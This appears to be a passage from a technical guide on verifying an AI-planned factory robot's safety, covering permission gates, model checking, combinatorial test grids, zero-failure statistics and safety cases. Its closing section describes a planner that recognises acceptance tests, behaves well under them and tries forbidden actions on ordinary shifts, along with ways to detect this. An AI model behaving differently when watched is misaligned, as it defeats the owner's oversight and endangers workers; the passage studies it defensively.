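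The compliance monitor needs data from a source other than the robot's own sensors. If both rely on the same camera, and it misses a worker standing behind some drums, the monitor will record that the room was empty and the robot complied. During tests, a human observer or a separate set of sensors should record where each person was.

### Covering every run of a simplified model

A monitor checks one run at a time, while *model checking* covers all possible runs of a simplified model of the system by working through every state the model can reach.

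For the solvent store, the description could record whether the time is within permitted hours, whether the room is occupied, whether the latest sensor reading is "empty", "occupied" or "unknown", and whether the robot is away from the store, at its door or inside. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 states. The description also lists how states can change. For example, people can walk in at any time, and the gate lets the robot in during permitted hours if the latest reading is "empty".

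When a model checker finds a violation, it returns the steps that led there. Here it would find this run:

1. At 22:30 the store is empty and the robot is at the door.
2. The sensor reports "empty", and the gate permits entry.
3. A colleague steps in before the next reading.
4. The robot enters.

The gate worked correctly at every step, yet the robot entered an occupied room. More frequent readings make this less likely but can't rule it out. A latch could rule it out if it kept people from entering between the last reading and the robot's arrival, while still letting anyone inside leave. When the latch is added to the description, the third step is impossible and the checker finds no violation, provided every reading is correct when the sensor takes it.

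The description leaves the robot model out of the 36 states and allows it to request any action at any moment, so the result holds however badly the model plans.

A statement can also pass for the wrong reason. If somebody forgot to let the clock reach 22:00, the robot would never enter the store, so the statement that it never enters an occupied store would pass. Hu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a rule passes because its condition can never arise. The team should therefore also confirm that the robot fetches a can in at least one run.

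Every extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) says this growth is one reason engineers turned to monitors as a lighter alternative. A VLA with its camera images is too large to model-check in this way, but the gate and the rules are small enough.

Engineers can also prove things about the program that will run on the robot, which avoids mistakes in translating a checked description into code. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, wrote a safety monitor in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. The monitor sorts each situation into four levels of risk and picks the mildest response allowed at that level. Rashid proved, among other things, that it never lets the robot carry on as normal in a situation it has classed as unsafe. The proof doesn't cover the sensors or the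 choice of distance and force limits. The monitor also has no clock and no way to identify a supervisor, so the factory would have to add both before the monitor could check the owner's rules.

### Building a test grid

The sensors and the robot model still need trials. A simple grid for the factory has five factors with four values each:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Zone | Aisle, solvent store, parts cage, break room |
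| Time | Morning, afternoon, evening before 22:00, night |
| People in the zone | Nobody, one worker, the named supervisor, both |
| Sensors | Working, blocked, frozen on an old reading, disagreeing |
| Task | Drive through, fetch an item, open a door or cupboard, record video |

Testing all 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations on a real robot would take about 85 hours at five minutes each, and the team would have to repeat the tests after many changes.

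*Pairwise testing* covers every pair of values at least once instead of every combination of all five factors. The five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 160. One test covers ten of these, so the team needs at least 16 tests. A set of 16 tests can cover all 160, and running it takes 80 minutes.

The reduction in tests grows with the number of factors. *Access Control Policy Tool ACPT* gives the example of 34 on-off switches, which have 17 billion possible settings. Eleven tests cover every combination of settings for any two switches, and 522 do so for any six.

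Combinatorial testing works well when each failure depends on only a few factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors cause most software failures and that nearly all involve six or fewer. In one web server, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, one or two factors caused about 70 percent of failures, and three or fewer caused almost 90 percent. These figures come from conventional software, and a robot's model may also fail because of the lighting or the way a worker phrases a request.

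Covering every pair of factors isn't enough for the solvent store. Suppose the robot enters an occupied store only at night when its camera has frozen on an old image of an empty room. Just one of the 16 tests puts the robot at the store at night, and the chance that its camera is frozen in that test is one in four. Covering every combination of three factors takes 64 tests. Covering every combination of four takes 256 and would be certain to include this case. The team could run all 1,024 tests in simulation and 64 on the real robot, plus any others that the owner is particularly worried about.

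The rule set can supply the expected answer for each test, as it can for the training examples. *Rule Based Systems and the Intersection of Formal Methods and Testing* generates one group of tests that the system should permit and another that it should deny, so any other result is an error. If a rule is wrong, the expected answers that depend on it will be wrong too, so the owner should check a sample of them.

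A value such as "night" also has to become an actual time, and the most useful times are close to the limits. The team should add at least these cases:

- The clock reads 21:59:59, 22:00:00, 05:59:59 or 06:00:00, and the nights when the clocks change.
- The robot reaches the store just before and just after 05:51, its latest entry time.
- Someone in the aisle is 2.9 or 3.1 metres away.
- The supervisor has one foot outside the marked area, or has left their badge on a hook beside the cage.
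- A sensor reading is a moment younger or older than the age limit.
- A colleague walks into the store just after the gate permits entry.

### Withdrawing permission at random moments

If engineers choose when to withdraw permission during a test, they will tend to choose moments they have already planned for. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing it at random points and comparing the robot's behavior with the approved exit plan.

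Purely random timing can miss short stages. If opening the can takes five seconds of a five-minute visit, 100 random withdrawals have about a 19 percent chance of all missing that stage. A better test would divide the visit into stages and pick, say, 20 random moments in each.

Tests should also vary what causes the permission to change, such as the clock reaching 06:00, a colleague walking in, the worker cancelling the order or the network failing. Early trials should use water instead of solvent and a dummy instead of a colleague.

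### Measures to report together

A low violation rate means little by itself, since a robot can earn one by standing still. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore want separate figures for safety, authorization and useful work. For the factory, four measures cover most of what the owner needs. The results below are invented:

| Measure | How to count it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions | Forbidden actions the robot carried out, divided by the chances it had to do so | 0 of 300 |
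| Permitted work completed | Permitted jobs finished within the rules, divided by all permitted jobs | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| False blocks | Permitted actions the gate blocked, divided by all permitted actions proposed | 12 of 4,000 (0.3%) |
| Time to safe exit | From the moment a condition fails to the moment the robot reaches its exit state | Typically 22 seconds, at most 171 |

The team should measure the exit time from the moment the colleague crosses the threshold, so that it includes any sensor delay before the gate registers the crossing. They should also record how long the withdrawal of permission took to reach the motors.

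Combining the measures into one score would let fast work make up for a violation. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a test for robots that pick things up, computes a combined score but also requires the robot to meet five separate limits. For example, the robot must grasp successfully at least 92 percent of the time and must not collide with anything. The owner could also set a limit for each measure before testing begins. Zhou and Zhang point out that mistakenly blocking permitted work makes the robot less useful but stays within the owner's rules, whereas allowing anything beyond those rules requires new authorization.

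### What a clean record can establish

Suppose the robot breaks a rule with probability *p* whenever it has the chance. The probability that it gets through *n* independent trials without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that a clean record can't rule out with 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a violation | Highest rate not ruled out |
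|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 109 | 2.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

AuthGuard-R, the gate that rejected 109 of 109 unauthorized actions, could therefore still miss up to about 2.7 percent of such actions. At that rate, if a robot's planner proposed five forbidden actions a day, the gate would let through about one a week. With the invented result of 0 violations in 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, and a single violation would have raised that limit to about 1.6 percent.

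Even these figures are too favourable if the trials resemble one another. If AuthGuard-R's 109 rejections count as only five independent trials, one for each kind of unauthorized action, the highest failure rate not ruled out is about 45 percent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials often share a set-up or an operator. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a long run of tests without failures can reduce confidence, because the tests may have been too alike to expose a fault.

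The team also has to choose the system's settings before the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that choosing them afterwards makes the result look better than it is. For example, a team could easily test a person detector, lower its alarm threshold until it catches everyone in the recordings, and then report no misses. Anyone reading a supplier's claim of "0 percent violations" should also ask how many trials there were. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that some AI developers reported zeros without giving the number of trials.

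### Which layer can carry a performance level

The limit for PL d is one dangerous failure in a million hours. By the same rule of three, a team that relied only on running the robot would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. That would take one robot about 340 years, or a hundred robots nearly three and a half years. The team would have to start again whenever a software change might affect the result.

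Engineers therefore establish a performance level by calculating the failure rate of a safety function from the known failure rates of its parts, rather than by running the machine and waiting for failures. They also add duplicate channels and self-tests that catch faults. They can do this for a laser scanner, a safety controller and a set of brakes, but not for a large robot model, because it has no list of parts whose failures explain its mistakes. Some learned person detectors are certified at the lower performance levels, but they perform one narrow task.

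The gate's program is small enough to test with every possible input. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) estimated that a 32-core computer could do this in a day for software that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values, which have about 134 million combinations. A gate whose inputs cover four zones, the 1,440 minutes of the day, three possible readings for the room, three for the supervisor and ten kinds of action has only 518,400 combinations.

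Testing every combination would show that the gate's decisions are right, but not that its hardware is reliable or that the room is empty when the sensor reports that it is. Where a rule protects people from injury, the gate therefore needs safety-rated hardware as well as a suitably rated sensor. The required safety level shouldn't depend on the robot's AI model, so the certified functions have to keep people safe whatever the model does.

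### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It is especially useful here because existing robot safety frameworks were meant for predictable machines in controlled settings, as Hsu argues in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* (2026). The factory can use the same document to show that the robot follows the owner's other rules, such as the one about video.

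A case for the solvent store might rest on these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The rules express what the owner wants | Solver queries and the owner's review | After any change to the rules |
| The gate applies them correctly | Tests of every input, model checking | After a change to the rules or the gate |
| No command can bypass the gate | Attempts to send commands straight to the motors | After adding a tool, program or network connection |
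| The sensors find people in the store | Trials with staff crouching behind drums and wearing protective suits | After moving drums, shelves, lights or sensors |
| The robot exits as planned | Braking measurements and random withdrawals | After a change of model, gripper, load or floor |
| The robot completes permitted work | Jobs in simulation and on site | After a change of model, prompt or tools |

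Most of the tests run in simulation, which can cover the whole grid overnight and include cases too dangerous to stage, such as a person running into the robot's path. But simulated images tend to be cleaner, and simulated people better behaved, than those in the factory. Before putting the robot to work, the owner runs a *site acceptance test* in the building, with the real door, badges, lighting and supervisor.

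Once the robot is working, its operators can use logs to check that it complies. Each entry should record the action the model proposed, the version of the rules in force, the sensor readings, the gate's decision and the command that reached the motors. The operators should then write new tests based on near misses and on cases where the gate blocked an action it should have allowed.

The owner can also limit how much the evidence has to prove at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument about aircraft. An airliner type may complete only about a thousand test flights before certification, though its fleet will make many millions. The test flights only have to justify the first six months of flying by a small fleet, and each period without failures then supports the next. The factory could begin with one robot and a person watching the solvent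 store, and remove the watcher after a few months if the logs support it.

### After an update or a new floor plan

The proofs about the gate still hold for a new robot model, because they cover any request a model could make. But the new model can change how often the robot tries forbidden actions, refuses permitted ones or needs an awkward exit. *Physical AI* notes that even changing how often the robot receives commands, or how many past images the model gets, creates a different system from the one the team tested.

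Twenty trials are too few to show that the new model works as well as the old one. According to the same survey, it takes about 356 trials of each version to reliably distinguish a success rate of 70 percent from 60 percent. A method that checks the results as they come in can cut that number by up to 32 percent.

If the factory moves the parts cage, the model may not need retraining, but the team needs to check the zone map, the marked area, the exit routes and the camera coverage. The position error may also change, because the robot will have different walls to measure against. The team should repeat the boundary cases for every zone whose edges have moved.

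When someone changes the rules, a solver can compare the old and new versions and check whether the new one permits more. This catches edits that look stricter than they are. In an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, somebody widens a permission by adding a condition to an exception. The owner would make the same mistake by changing "no recording while anyone is there" to "no recording while anyone is there and the lights are on". A supplier can also widen what the robot may do by updating a tool, without any change to the rules, so Wei and Xiong check every call against the list of effects for the tool's current version.

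### Models that recognise tests

Some language models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. A planner built on one might stay away from the solvent store throughout an acceptance test and then try to enter it on an ordinary night. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a related problem with approving software agents after a number of clean runs. The operator needs to know how often the agent fails without a reviewer present, but those runs only measure failures under review.

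The team can make tests harder to recognise by mixing them into normal shifts and having real workers make the requests in their own words. It can also compare the logs from tests with those from normal work. If the planner proposes forbidden actions on 2 of every 1,000 jobs in tests but 15 of every 1,000 at work, either the tests were too easy or the planner behaved differently in them. In both cases, the owner should use the higher figure.

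The gate makes the same comparison whether or not the planner has recognised a test. The team should still test the gate with a program that deliberately requests forbidden actions, because a planner that behaves well during the test would give the gate very little to block.
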